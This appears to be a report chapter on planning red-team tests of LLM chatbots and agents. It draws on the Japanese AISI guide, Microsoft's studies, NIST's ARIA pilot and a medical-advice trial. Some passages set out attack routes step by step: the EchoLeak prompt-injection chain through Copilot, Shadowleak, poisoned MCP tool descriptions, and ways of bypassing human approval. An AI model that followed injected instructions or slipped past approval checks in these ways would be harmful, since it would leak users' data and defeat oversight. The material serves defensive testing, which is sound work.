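This choice affects the cost of the test and what its results mean. For the finance files, the dealer's testers could note that the search component has no permission check, show that a search returns the title of another customer's file, or retrieve a dummy file in full. If the contract doesn't specify which of these the testers must do, the dealer may expect proof but receive only a list of suspected weaknesses.

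Owners' terms also limit how far testing can go. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises against attacks that could overload a commercial service, because other customers share it. A company that runs an open-source model only for its own use can test for overload.

The schedule has to fit the release date and the developers' own tests, and leave time for repairs. The institute lets the team revise it after devising the attacks, which is sensible because nobody knows at the start how many there will be.

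To prepare the environment, the testers obtain accounts, keys and logs, and notify the owners of any system that the attacks might affect. They may also ask security staff to suppress alerts, since a red-team test can trigger many of them. Suppressing alerts conflicts with a later step, in which the institute wants the report to state whether the operators noticed successful attacks, because staff can't notice an attack if they have switched off the alert for it. The dealer could suppress alerts during the automated part of the test and leave them on for a few manual attacks.

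The last planning step is to set the escalation flow, a list of whom to contact if the system fails, the testers find an urgent fault or a real attack starts during the test. The parties also agree on the conditions for stopping.

### Development, staging and production

Testers can work in the development environment (where programmers build the application), in staging (a close copy of the live system) or in production (the live system itself). The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that tests in production can degrade the service, affect its defences and damage a system that learns from its users. It also warns that results from the other two environments may differ from those in production.

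The guide gives little detail about these differences. For example, the development copy of the dealer's chatbot might have ten sample documents, no output filter and one account with every permission. Testers could flood it with requests or fill its index with false documents without harming anyone, but with only one account, they couldn't find out whether one clerk can open another's files.

The staging copy might have the right filters and accounts but a month-old index and nobody watching its alerts. A test there could miss a confidential file that someone uploaded last week, and it would not show whether the dealer's staff respond to alerts.

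Production has the current documents and the real staff, but testers have to limit their attacks there. They shouldn't plant a false warranty that a clerk might quote to a customer, so production is a poor place to find out how much damage a planted document can do. The institute also suggests that the dealer consider temporarily relaxing its defences for the test as a precaution, but the testers would then be attacking a slightly different system from the one customers use.

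The dealer could reasonably run the destructive attacks in staging and repeat the harmless ones in production. The report should list the known differences between the two environments so that readers can judge which staging results also apply to production.

### Access points and the order of attacks

An access point is a place where an attacker can reach the system. The Japan AI Safety Institute starts with broad categories: the internet, an office or development site, and a data centre. The example diagram in its guide is more specific and marks the user's input, the internal documents, the external sources and a commercial database connected to the application.

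Access points should match the attackers in the threat model. The thief with a doctored valuation report uses the dealer's upload page, while a dishonest clerk uses an ordinary login from the office.

During planning, the testers only list possible access points. They choose which to use after writing risk scenarios, which describe what could go wrong and what damage would follow. Each risk scenario leads to one or more attack scenarios that specify the environment, access point and methods. One attack might target the live system from the internet with no inside knowledge, while another might take place in the development environment and use the design documents.

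The institute suggests planning attacks at three places for each risk:

- before the model, where the attacker has to get past the input filter or plant text in a document;
- at the model, where the attacker needs it to produce a harmful output;
- after the model, where the output has to get past any remaining checks and cause damage.

If an access point is too difficult to test, the team can use a simulation or a study of the documents instead of attacking it. It may also decide against an attack for ethical, legal or social reasons. The institute still wants such high-risk scenarios in the report, which lets readers who took no part in the planning see what was excluded.

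Before they attack the whole application, the testers try individual prompts, because many attack scenarios share a first step. For example, a thief who wants customer records and a vandal who wants to delete bookings may both need the model to ignore the dealer's instructions. Testing this step first saves the testers from working it out separately for each scenario. An automated tool sends a large collection of known attack prompts, and experts check the apparent successes by hand because many of them are false.

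The testers then work backwards from the damage they want to demonstrate. They decide what text the model would have to produce and adapt a prompt that might produce it. Finally, they run the attack through the whole application to see whether the damage occurs. The prompt tests alone can't establish this, because the output filter might block the text or the other components might not act on it.

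This order carries a risk because a prompt that fails when a tester types it might work when the model reads it in a retrieved document. Results from the first stage can therefore suggest attacks, but they are a weak reason to discard any. The institute allows for this by advising testers to change the prompts and explore further once they see how the application responds.

### What the sample test covered and found

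The Japan AI Safety Institute tried its red-teaming method on a chatbot that uses a company's internal documents to answer employees' questions. The employees use the chatbot for security work. The target included the application, a tuned model, a plug-in and the internal documents, and the assets to protect were company know-how and personal information. The institute published the results in Japanese in a sample final report, a supplement to its *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2025).

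Before starting, the testers arranged for the index to contain a confidential file that an employee had supposedly uploaded by mistake and another file that an attacker had supposedly tampered with. The report describes these as conditions chosen to let attacks succeed. They make the test more efficient, but the testers could not learn from it how often employees misplace a confidential file, only what the chatbot does with one.

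The annex from the Japan AI Safety Institute lists seven risk scenarios:

- R-1: malicious prompts bypass the system's intended behaviour.
- R-2: false data in the document store corrupts the answers.
- R-3: an attacker overloads the system.
- R-4: manipulated input produces harmful answers.
- R-5: users read documents that they have no right to see, because access to the chatbot and access to the documents don't match.
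- R-6: an administrator uploads a restricted document by mistake.
- R-7: garbled or unexpected input makes the output unstable.

The team shelved R-5 because, according to a planning table in the annex, the test environment did not manage access rights. That is understandable, since testers can't bypass a permission check that doesn't exist. But R-5 is the dealer's finance-file problem, perhaps the most important one for a RAG application with several kinds of user. If the live system did have permission checks, they went untested because the test environment lacked them. If it had none, any user could potentially read any document in the index, and the team could have reported that without running an attack.

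The seven risk scenarios led to 21 attack scenarios, which led to 70 written procedures. The testers ran 61 of these after shelving R-5. They also ran 12 procedures they had modified and 27 they had added, and sent about 10,000 prompts to the model itself. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, seven procedures succeeded or possibly succeeded. Four were among the original 61, one was modified and two were new.

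The modified and new procedures are a good reason not to fix every test case in the contract. Without them, the team would have missed three of the seven results, including the only one that suggested users could extract the system instructions. The dealer's scope could fix the targets and limits but reserve some hours for attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

The final report groups the seven results into three vulnerabilities. Users could override the system instructions, users might be able to extract those instructions, and the application did not adequately filter confidential documents. For each successful procedure, the report records an identifier, the prompt, the outcome, the related values and the risk. Although the guide tells testers to set the number of repetitions in advance, the report does not record how many times they tried each procedure, so attack success rates can't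 be calculated from the seven results. The institute also cautions that the testers did not always confirm that an attack worked, because their aim was to find possible weaknesses.

### Who rates the severity

The institute's example method scores feasibility and impact from one to three points each and adds the scores. A total of five or six is high and calls for action in the current system, while a three or four can wait until the system's next replacement. A high-impact attack that only an expert could carry out gets four points, the same as a minor fault that anyone could trigger, although the dealer would probably care much more about the attack.

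The annex and the final report also rate the misplaced confidential file differently. Before the test, the planning table in the annex rated this risk, R-6, high on both scales, for a total of six points. The test then showed that the chatbot would reveal information from such a file. Yet the final report from the Japan AI Safety Institute rates the corresponding vulnerability medium on both scales, for a total of four. The report gives no reason for the lower rating and concludes that none of the vulnerabilities needs urgent action.

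The guide's division of work could encourage people to play down a real danger, although the figures come from a teaching example and don't show that anyone did. The attackers write the factual report, and the managers who develop and provide the system write the final one, which includes the business impact and the risk ratings. These managers know the business best, but they would also have to pay for or explain an urgent repair. The dealer's scope should state who rates the findings and require a written reason when someone changes a rating after the test.

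### How far the guide reaches beyond the software

The guide gives some attention to people. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants domain experts, such as doctors and pharmacists for a medical application, to help write the scenarios. It also suggests personas, imagined users with particular needs and habits. The planning table for the sample test includes both attackers, such as a disgruntled employee, and possible victims, such as a new employee who relies on the chatbot. This is better than testing with no user in mind, but the team imagined these people rather than observing real ones, and the roles in the final report include no ordinary user of the chatbot.

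The guide also lists seven values that red teaming must cover, including fairness, privacy and the prevention of misinformation. In the sample test, the team set a low required level for fairness because only employees use the chatbot and its answers don't go directly to customers, and the planning table greys out the fairness column. The testers tried to provoke hate speech, but none of the 21 attack scenarios compares the answers different groups of people would get.

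Misinformation got a high required level because an employee who trusts a false answer could cause a security incident at a customer's business. But the final report from the Japan AI Safety Institute states that the team did not check whether the chatbot's answers were true, and it advises users to check them instead. The scope included a planted false document but not ordinary wrong answers, which may well be more common for the clerk with the warranty question.

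The team also relies on people as a safeguard, judging harmful output unlikely to cause real trouble because employees and their superiors review the text before a customer sees it. The team may be right, but it reports no test of this review, which approval fatigue could weaken. In the proposed repairs, the space for process improvements is blank for two of the three vulnerabilities. For the third, the team lists an authorisation mechanism, which is mostly a software change.

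The method is therefore strong at the system level and much weaker at the socio-technical level. A client can use the method's inventory, access points and scenarios almost unchanged, but has to add tests with people. The dealer could test one safeguard with little effort by giving its sales clerks thirty chatbot answers to approve, five of them with a wrong price or warranty term, and counting how many of the five they catch.

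## Finding faults in the software around the model in Microsoft's product tests

The Japan AI Safety Institute tried its method on a single chatbot, so its results can't show whether other products have the same kinds of fault. Microsoft's AI Red Team, formed in 2018, had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. It described this work in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025).

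SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* breaks these products down as 45% apps and features, 24% models without an application around them, 16% plugins (add-ons that connect a model to another service) and 15% copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants). These percentages count the products tested, so they don't show where Microsoft found the most faults.

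Between 2021 and 2024 the team gave more of its attention to harmful content and other harms to users, alongside conventional security. It also became much busier, with 67 operations in 2024, according to the technology news site DIGIT, and more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). If Microsoft counts operations the same way in all these documents, probably more than half of those in the study took place in 2024, its last year, so the study is mostly evidence about the products of that year, before agents that act through tools became common.

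### Describing a test in five parts

Microsoft's team describes every test in five parts. The system is the model or application under test. The actor is the person the testers imitate, either an attacker or an ordinary user. Tactics, techniques and procedures are the stages of an attack, the methods used at each stage and the exact steps for repeating the attack. The weakness is the fault that makes the attack possible, and the impact is the damage that follows.

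A client can scope a test by filling in this description beforehand, listing a suspected weakness and using the impact as the failure criterion. The table does this for two of the paper's cases, one with an attacker and one with an ordinary user.

| Part | Video-processing service | Chatbot and a user in distress | What the scope must settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | AI service that accepts video files, including the software libraries it uses | Chatbot built on a language model | Components and versions |
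| Actor | Attacker who can upload a file | Distressed person who has no wish to attack anything | Whom the testers imitate, and what that person can do |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Look for weak components, then upload a malicious file | Hold conversations of several turns about the person's distress | Permitted methods |
| Weakness | Outdated version of FFmpeg, a program that processes video | Inadequate safety training of the model | Suspected weak points, which testers may revise |
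| Impact | Access to internal resources and greater privileges | Possible harm to the user's mental health | What counts as a failure |

In the video case, the attacker could use the outdated program to make Microsoft's server send requests to internal systems that outsiders can't reach. The fault didn't depend on the model's behavior, so a team that only sent the model hostile prompts would have missed it. An engineer checking a list of installed software might have found it quickly.

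That list would be useless in the distressed user's case, where the target is what the model writes over a whole conversation. The model can answer well at first and still give a harmful reply ten turns later. The scope also has to name somebody qualified to judge the answers, since a security engineer may not recognize a harmful reply to a person in crisis.

The target can also depend on the actor within one product. Suppose customers can send the car dealer's chatbot photos of a car they want to trade in. The target is the upload service and the network behind it if the actor is a thief, but it is the chatbot's answer if the actor is a customer who has just crashed her car and wants to know whether she can still sell it. In its post about the study, Microsoft draws a related distinction between the risks of enterprise users and those of consumers. The dealer's clerks and customers should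 therefore have separate entries in the scope, even though they use the same chatbot.

Microsoft chose the cases in the study and doesn't report how many serious faults came from the model and how many from the software around it. The cases show that a model test can miss a serious fault, but the dealer can't use them to decide how to divide two weeks of testing. The paper's advice to begin with the possible damage and work backwards is more helpful for that. If the worst outcome is losing the customer list, the testers should start with every way the list could get out.

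### EchoLeak and the route out of Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found such a route in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and the company files the employee has access to. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from public information but did not repeat it.

The attacker could not use Copilot but could send an employee an email containing instructions for it. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The attack began when the employee later asked Copilot a question that caused it to read the email, and six components took part:

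- The retrieval component put the outsider's email into the same prompt as internal information.
- A classifier meant to catch injected instructions missed these, because they read like ordinary business text.
- The model followed the instructions and placed confidential details inside a web address in its answer.
- An output filter that removes outside links didn't recognize the form of link used.
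- The chat window automatically tried to load an image from the address.
- A browser rule allowed the window to contact only approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request.

The online draft guideline puts EchoLeak under the model level, but the model that answered the question is only one of the components on this list. Somebody testing that model alone could have pasted in a similar email and seen the model follow its instructions. This would have been a real finding, but it would not have shown that data could leave the company, because the bare model has no mailbox and no chat window that loads images. A strange web address in its answer would have stayed as text on the tester's screen. Testing the Teams service alone might not have revealed a problem either, since the service was meant to fetch outside content.

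Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers in May 2025 and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it against customers. The public record, CVE-2025-32711, appeared on 11 June in CVE, the international catalogue of known software faults. Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical) and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), according to the copy of the record kept by GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database.

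Both scores are for an attack that needs no account and no help from the user. They differ because Microsoft judged that the fault affected resources beyond the vulnerable component and let an attacker alter some data, while the US database's score includes neither effect. So the severity rating of a chain like this depends partly on where the assessor draws the boundary around a component. In the scope, the dealer should ask the testers to rate the whole chain as well as each fault in it.

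If the scope for Copilot had excluded Teams because it was another department's product, the testers could not have tested the last step of the attack. The dealer can avoid this mistake by listing every address that its chat window may contact, such as its image host or a service that counts visitors. The testers can then try to send dummy data out through each one. If an address belongs to another company, they need that company's permission too.

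This list may also show where a repair would help most. In a theoretical comparison of defenses, Reddy and Gujral expect strict limits on outside addresses to stop the automatic leak, even if the model obeys the email. They did not test this, but it is a plausible reason for the dealer to fix its own software first instead of waiting for a model that ignores every malicious instruction.

Sometimes data leaves without passing through the user's computer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Shadowleak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email made the research agent send data from the inbox to an attacker's web address. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all their repeated controlled tests. The request came from the provider's servers,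 so neither the user's browser nor the employer's monitoring software could have recorded it. If the dealer's testers can see only the dealer's logs, they can't conclude from a clean log that no data left.

### What a threat model and a tool leave out

Testers would have looked for EchoLeak only if they had imagined an attacker who can send email but can't open Copilot. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that the threat model determines which tests are in scope and which results count as harmful. It gives the example of a bank that hires people to break into its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the testers lockpicks. If it fears a smooth talker who persuades an employee to open the vault, it gives them personnel files. If the testers fail with lockpicks, the bank still knows little about whether a smooth talker would succeed.

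CSET makes the same argument about software tools, because every tool is designed around assumptions about the attacker and target. Of the 23 red-teaming resources it surveyed, 18 could run tests directly and 5 only helped testers, for example by writing prompts. NVIDIA's Garak comes with ready-made tests centered on prompt injection. It is quick to run, but its fixed prompts may miss an attack that develops over several turns. AISI's Inspect lets testers build their own evaluations, but they have to supply the prompts and write the code.

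More than half of the evaluation tools used an AI model to judge the answers. CSET found no tools that explicitly supported human scoring, and no discussion of how reliable the AI scores were. This is a serious gap for the dealer, because a general-purpose AI judge has no information about which discounts a clerk may offer.

CSET did not run the tools against a common target, so the survey can't show how many faults each would miss. It does suggest that when a security firm names its tool in a proposal, the dealer should ask which actor the tool imitates, where its text enters the application and what counts as a success.

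*Securing the AI Agent*, a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), goes further and matches a different method to each of four parts of an agent: infrastructure, tools and their protocols, the agent's behavior, and the model. For infrastructure, Tencent's software checks installed components against more than 1,400 rules about known vulnerabilities. This test suits problems like the outdated FFmpeg, and it gives the same result every time. For tools, another AI model reads the code and descriptions. Testing the agent's behavior requires a conversation with it, and testing the model requires making many jailbreak attempts and measuring the success rate.

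The report matches methods to targets convincingly, although it is also an argument for Tencent's own product. A client who runs the four kinds of test separately still needs someone to try a complete attack route like EchoLeak's, from the incoming email to the outgoing data.

### When the owner should test the model too

In *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, Microsoft advises its customers against testing only their own software and leaving the model to the AI company, as the dealer might decide to do after EchoLeak. Microsoft red-teams the models it hosts and adds filters to them, but it still tells the owner of an application to test the base model with its safety system on. The owner should then test the application through the interface people use, and test both the model and the application before and after adding safeguards. Microsoft gives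 this advice because general tests can't anticipate each application's context.

That is more than a small business needs for every risk. The developer has biologists and special versions of the model for testing whether it could help make a weapon, and the dealer has neither. The dealer can reasonably rely on the developer's system card for such a question, provided the card covers the same model version and safeguards that the dealer gets.

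The dealer has to check the safeguards in particular. Tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that protection against some requests can depend almost entirely on the classifiers around the model. A customer who rents a model through the API should therefore ask whether the service includes the classifiers used in the card's tests.

Other questions require a test because a system card can't answer them. No card will include how often the model promises a discount that the dealer never authorized. If somebody has trained the model further on the dealer's old customer emails, the card describes a different model. Tests are also needed for kinds of input that the developer barely tested. In one of Microsoft's cases, a model that accepts images gave advice on identity theft that it would otherwise have refused to give, because the instructions were written on an image. A dealer that invites customers to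 upload photos should test its own product for this.

A model upgrade is another reason to test, even if the new model's card looks better. According to SC Media's account of Microsoft's study, larger models tend to follow instructions more closely and can be better at reading encoded text. Suppose the dealer's input filter blocks certain words, and an attacker encodes them. The old model can't decode the message but the new one can, so the upgrade creates a gap in the dealer's protection even though the filter hasn't changed.

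These model tests can be short. The testers could put the same dealer-specific questions to the rented model, with the dealer's standing instructions, and then to the finished chatbot. If the model often offers the forbidden discount and the chatbot never does, the output filter is probably the only thing blocking it, and the dealer should be careful about changing the filter. If the model passes but the chatbot fails, the engineers can look first at what the application adds to the prompt. In its guide, Microsoft asks testers to record which interface they used, which the dealer needs to know to make this comparison.

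### Tools and permissions as part of the target

The software around the model matters even more in an agent, which can act through tools. According to Microsoft's 2026 transparency report, an agent's risk increasingly depends on how its developers combine models, tools and permissions, and evaluations of individual models are less effective at finding problems in the combination.

Adding one permission to an agent can open many new routes for an attacker. Stealing data as in EchoLeak requires a way to get text in, something private for the agent to read and a way to get data out. If the dealer's agent has three sources of outside text, four private data stores and two tools that can send data, there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 possible routes. A third sending tool raises the number to 36. Many of these routes won't work, but the count is a reason for the dealer to remove unnecessary permissions before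 paying anyone to test them. For every tool that remains, the scope should state what it can read, change and send, and whether it acts with the clerk's rights or an administrator's.

The target should also include the text that describes each tool. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which each tool has a description in ordinary language. The model treats this description as trusted information, so a malicious description can redirect the agent without any malicious code. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) counts 99 CVE records for MCP-related software in 2025. A supplier can also change a description after the test. Microsoft recommends locking the version of each description and watching for changes, and the dealer's report should list the versions the testers used.

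That update draws on twelve months of tests of deployed agents and adds seven kinds of failure to a list Microsoft first published in April 2025. Microsoft wants red teams to cover all seven and warns that model-level evaluation alone will not reveal some of them. The dealer can still exclude some, because it has only one agent, so one agent can't deceive another about its permissions, and that agent doesn't operate a screen, so hidden text in a window can't mislead it. The scope should record these reasons, because the first will no longer hold if the dealer adds a second agent.

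One of the new failures is an agent disclosing its own tools and internal design. Microsoft's testers often got this information just by asking, and it made many of their most damaging attacks possible. This strengthens the case for giving the dealer's testers the tool list.

Microsoft's testers exploited the bypass of human approval more consistently than any other failure. They wore people down with approval requests, took advantage of the agent not always asking, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. In several engagements, the whole attack ran without any human action after somebody started the agent. Microsoft reports a "very high frequency" of these bypasses but gives no counts, so the finding can't be turned into a success rate for the dealer's product.

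Testers can examine part of this problem without involving any staff. They can have the agent attempt the same sensitive action many times and check that the software asks for approval every time. They can also compare the request on the clerk's screen with the command the tool would carry out. If the screen shows only "update a customer record" but the command also emails that record to an outside address, even a careful clerk will approve the command without knowing about the email.

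## Testing with people in NIST's ARIA pilot and a medical-advice trial

Testers can check that the dealer's agent asks for approval before every sensitive action without involving any staff. But they have to watch people use the chatbot to find out whether the clerk reads the request, or whether a customer who gets a correct answer about a warranty understands it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) piloted its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) on seven applications from five organisations (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, 2025). NIST put the applications through three kinds of test, each with a different purpose (NIST, *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan*, 2024). Model testing uses fixed prompts to confirm what an application can do. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people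 use it for an ordinary task. Readers can therefore compare what attackers and ordinary users ran into on the same product.

### Three tests of the same applications

NIST used harmless tasks as stand-ins for serious risks. The table summarises the prompts and instructions that NIST (2025) published with the results.

| Scenario | Fixed prompts | Red teamer's goal | Field tester's task | Risk it stands in for |
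|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | 3 | Make the application reveal a plot twist | Learn about a series without spoilers | Leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | 8 | Get a recipe with a forbidden ingredient | Plan a meal around one's own diet | Faulty personalisation, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | 5 | Get false travel information, confidently stated | Plan a trip | Confident false statements |

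An application could break the rules by releasing prohibited content or by withholding permitted content. Withholding matters to the dealer as well. A chatbot that refuses to discuss any price would do very well in an attack, because it would never offer an unauthorised discount, but it would be useless to customers.

The stand-ins make the tests safe to repeat, but the results may not predict how an application behaves when the risk is serious. An application that keeps the end of a TV series secret could still leak a customer's finance file. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, leave it to each round of ARIA to establish how well its stand-ins work.

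Seven trained annotators judged 508 dialogues from the pilot. The design calls for not telling annotators which kind of test a dialogue came from, although Schwartz and colleagues concede that an attack is often easy to recognise. Red teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires after each session.

### How NIST calculated the scores

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the scoring with three of the applications, one for each scenario. The data came from 51 red teamers, 19 field testers and 196 annotated sessions. The researchers converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean a greater risk that the application is unreliable or unfit for its purpose.

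For each kind of test, NIST combined the annotators' answers into one score and the testers' answers into another, then averaged the two. Model testing had only the annotators' score, because no person had used the application. The overall score was the highest of the three test scores.

For the meal planner, for example, annotators answered five questions about the scripted dialogues, with scores of 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95, which average 6.30. The scores were 3.39 for red teaming and 2.80 for field testing, so the overall score is 6.30, the highest of the three.

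Taking the highest score prevents two good results from hiding a bad one. But the bad result here came from a script of eight prompts, and Greenberg and colleagues note that small samples produced it. The average of the three tests would have been 4.16. A client who wants a single number should agree on the formula before the test, because the choice between a maximum and an average can decide whether the product looks acceptable.

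### What attackers and ordinary users found

The next table gives the score for each kind of test, then the annotators' scores on two questions they answered for both red teaming and field testing.

| Score from 0 to 10 (higher is worse) | Travel planner | TV application | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
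| Broken rules, red teaming | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
| Broken rules, field testing | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |
| Out-of-date information, red teaming | 3.18 | 3.59 | 3.35 |
| Out-of-date information, field testing | 2.81 | 4.11 | 5.12 |

The travel planner did worst in red teaming, the TV application in field testing and the meal planner in model testing. If a client had left out any one of these tests, one of the three products would have looked better than it did in the full evaluation.

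NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because each had a different task. An application's total scores in field testing and red teaming are also hard to compare, since field testers answered questions that red teamers did not get. The last four rows allow a fairer comparison because annotators answered the same questions about both kinds of dialogue. All three applications broke more rules with attackers than with ordinary users. But out-of-date information was a bigger problem in ordinary use for the TV application and the meal planner, possibly because people with a real question ask about details that don't interest an attacker.

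None of these scores has a margin of error, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The scores for superfluous information, which Greenberg and colleagues list among the recurring problems, also look suspect because they are almost identical across the three applications, at 4.69 each in red teaming and 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing. The annotators made only 65 judgments in that whole category. The similarity probably comes more from the scoring than from three unrelated products being equally wordy.

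Field testers' opinions of an application also differed from the annotators' judgments. Testers gave the TV application the lowest possible risk score, 0.0, for revealing spoilers, but annotators who read the field-testing dialogues gave it 3.26 for broken rules. The application may have broken the rule against withholding harmless information, which would fit the testers' rating of 5.00, the middle of the scale, for the completeness of its answers. Or the testers may not have recognised a spoiler for a series they hadn't seen.

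For the meal planner, annotators scored the scripted dialogues at 6.30, while field testers' own answers came to 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: users missed problems that annotators noticed, the model performs poorly on isolated scripted prompts, or the script doesn't resemble the way people plan meals. If users did miss problems, that would be dangerous for someone with a nut allergy. The dealer shouldn't rely on a satisfaction survey either, because a customer can be happy with an answer about the warranty without noticing that it's wrong.

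NIST also acknowledges that it decided which questions measured reliability only after the testing, when it could already see the data. In future it plans to decide this during the design. It has not yet worked out how to weight the questions or express uncertainty. Greenberg and colleagues also leave formally validating the scoring method to future work. The questionnaire asked people how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, which is weaker evidence than whether they cooked it.

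The dealer can borrow ARIA's design but can't be certified through it, because ARIA is not a certification programme, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. NIST has since listed a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations among its publications. In August 2026 it was also seeking comments on TEVV-Athlon, a four-stage framework that organisations can use to design their own tests, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2026).

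### The medical-advice trial

All of ARIA's red teamers and field testers used an application. No comparison group did the same tasks without one, such as planning a meal with a cookbook, so the pilot can't show whether the applications left people better or worse off.

A randomised trial at the University of Oxford included such a comparison. Andrew Bean and co-authors published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 people and wrote ten medical scenarios. Participants had to say which condition might explain the symptoms and what the patient should do, such as stay at home or call an ambulance. The researchers assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source.

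On average, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3% when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

A lack of medical knowledge in the models can't explain the gap of about 60 percentage points on conditions. In the conversations, people left out important symptoms, and the models mixed good suggestions with poor ones, which people then had to tell apart. The gap on the course of action is much smaller, but the models alone were right about that only a little more than half the time, so clearer conversations would not have been enough.

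No attacker was involved. A red team trying to make the models recommend something dangerous could have found a real fault but missed the main one, that ordinary people with sensible questions often ended up with the wrong answer.

Bean and co-authors also tried using a language model to play the patient in place of human participants. Neither these simulated conversations nor scores on standard medical exam questions predicted the failures they saw with people. This finding is also relevant to the imagined users in the Japan AI Safety Institute's sample test. The dealer could use simulated customers to catch crude faults, such as a chatbot that never asks which car the customer means, but should not use them to estimate how many customers misunderstand the warranty.

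All three models date from spring 2024, and developers have released far more capable ones since. A newer model might ask about missing symptoms, so nobody should apply the trial's percentages to a chatbot built on a 2026 model. The participants also worked from written scenarios, and someone in pain may describe it differently. The comparison is still worth copying, because a new model's better score when tested alone would not show whether people do better with it.

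A small version would suit the dealer. The testers could ask sixty people whether the warranty on a particular hatchback covers the battery and what they would do if the battery failed. Half would use the chatbot and half the printed warranty. The testers would also put the same questions, worded in full, directly to the chatbot. If the chatbot does well alone but its users do worse than the people reading the printed warranty, a content filter will not fix the problem.

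### Are user studies red teaming?

A security tester might object that none of this is red teaming, because it involves no adversary, requires an experimental psychologist rather than a hacker, and takes time away from attacks. NIST's terminology supports the objection, since ARIA treats red teaming and field testing as separate kinds of test.

The objection is right about the methods. A contract should list a user study separately, with its own price, staff and failure criteria, so that the client doesn't buy one thing and get the other. But that doesn't justify leaving the study out of the scope. A dealer who reads "no serious findings" in a report on attacks may well believe that customers are safe. Schwartz and colleagues argue that red teaming can't give a complete picture of an application's risks on its own because it is adversarial. Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, in *Real-World AI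 Evaluation Design and Planning*, treat field testing and red teaming as two activities within one evaluation.

Older data from Google DeepMind suggest how much attackers can overlook. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) sorted dialogues from three red-teaming efforts by subject, along with conversations that real users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. Advice and recommendations were the largest subject among the flagged conversations, at 30%, but made up only 0.4% to 1.3% of each red-teaming collection.

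The comparison is rough because some of the red teamers had instructions to work on other subjects, and a user may flag an answer that is merely annoying. But the dealer's chatbot mostly gives advice, and a team that followed these red teamers' habits would hardly test that advice.

An attack is the right test when one success is enough to answer the question, as with the finance files, or when the harm requires someone who intends it. A user study is needed when the failure depends on what a person believes or does after reading the answer, as with the customer who thinks she has been promised a discount or the clerk who approves requests without reading them. Some risks need both tests. For example, to find out whether a malicious email can get past the clerk, the testers have to write the attack and then show the resulting approval request to clerks who are busy with other work.

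When the scope includes both red-team attacks and testing with study participants, the attacks should come first. NORC, a US research organisation, followed this order with a health assistant for people who care for older adults. Five of its staff, some of them non-technical, attacked the assistant before any participant used it, according to NORC's *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026). This spares participants the faults that a professional could have found quickly. But staff playing caregivers can't replace real caregivers, for much the same reason that simulated patients couldn't replace people in the Oxford trial.

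### Choosing users, languages and tasks

Testers who are free to test whatever they like tend to return to attacks they know. Weidinger and colleagues tried to prevent this by randomly generating instructions from up to five settings: the rule to break, how hard to push, the kind of use to imitate, a topic of the tester's choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target. In January 2024, 225 red teamers followed these instructions to produce 8,360 dialogues, averaging about 16 turns each.

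The dealer could do the same with a short list. One tester might get "buyer with poor credit, asks about monthly payments, in Spanish, polite", and another "owner after an accident, asks about trade-in value, in English, upset". The parties can also use the list to see which combinations nobody has tested. Five kinds of customer, six tasks and three languages make 90 combinations, so the parties would have to choose which to test in a two-week engagement, and the scope should record the ones they left out.

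It is easy to forget to test in other languages because most ready-made collections of hostile prompts are in English. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues add that institutions in richer countries produce most of these collections, and that risks can arise over several turns and between languages and cultures. If a fifth of the dealer's customers write in Spanish, an English-only test doesn't show how the system responds to them, and the filter may well handle Spanish less well than the model does.

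Test tasks should reflect what real users need to do. ARIA's field testers followed a brief instruction but planned meals around their own diets and trips around their own tastes. The dealer's testers could take tasks from complaints, chat logs and the questions that clerks hear most often. The testers should include people who find the chatbot hard to use, such as those who rarely type or who rely on a screen reader, because volunteers from the dealer's own office probably won't have these difficulties.

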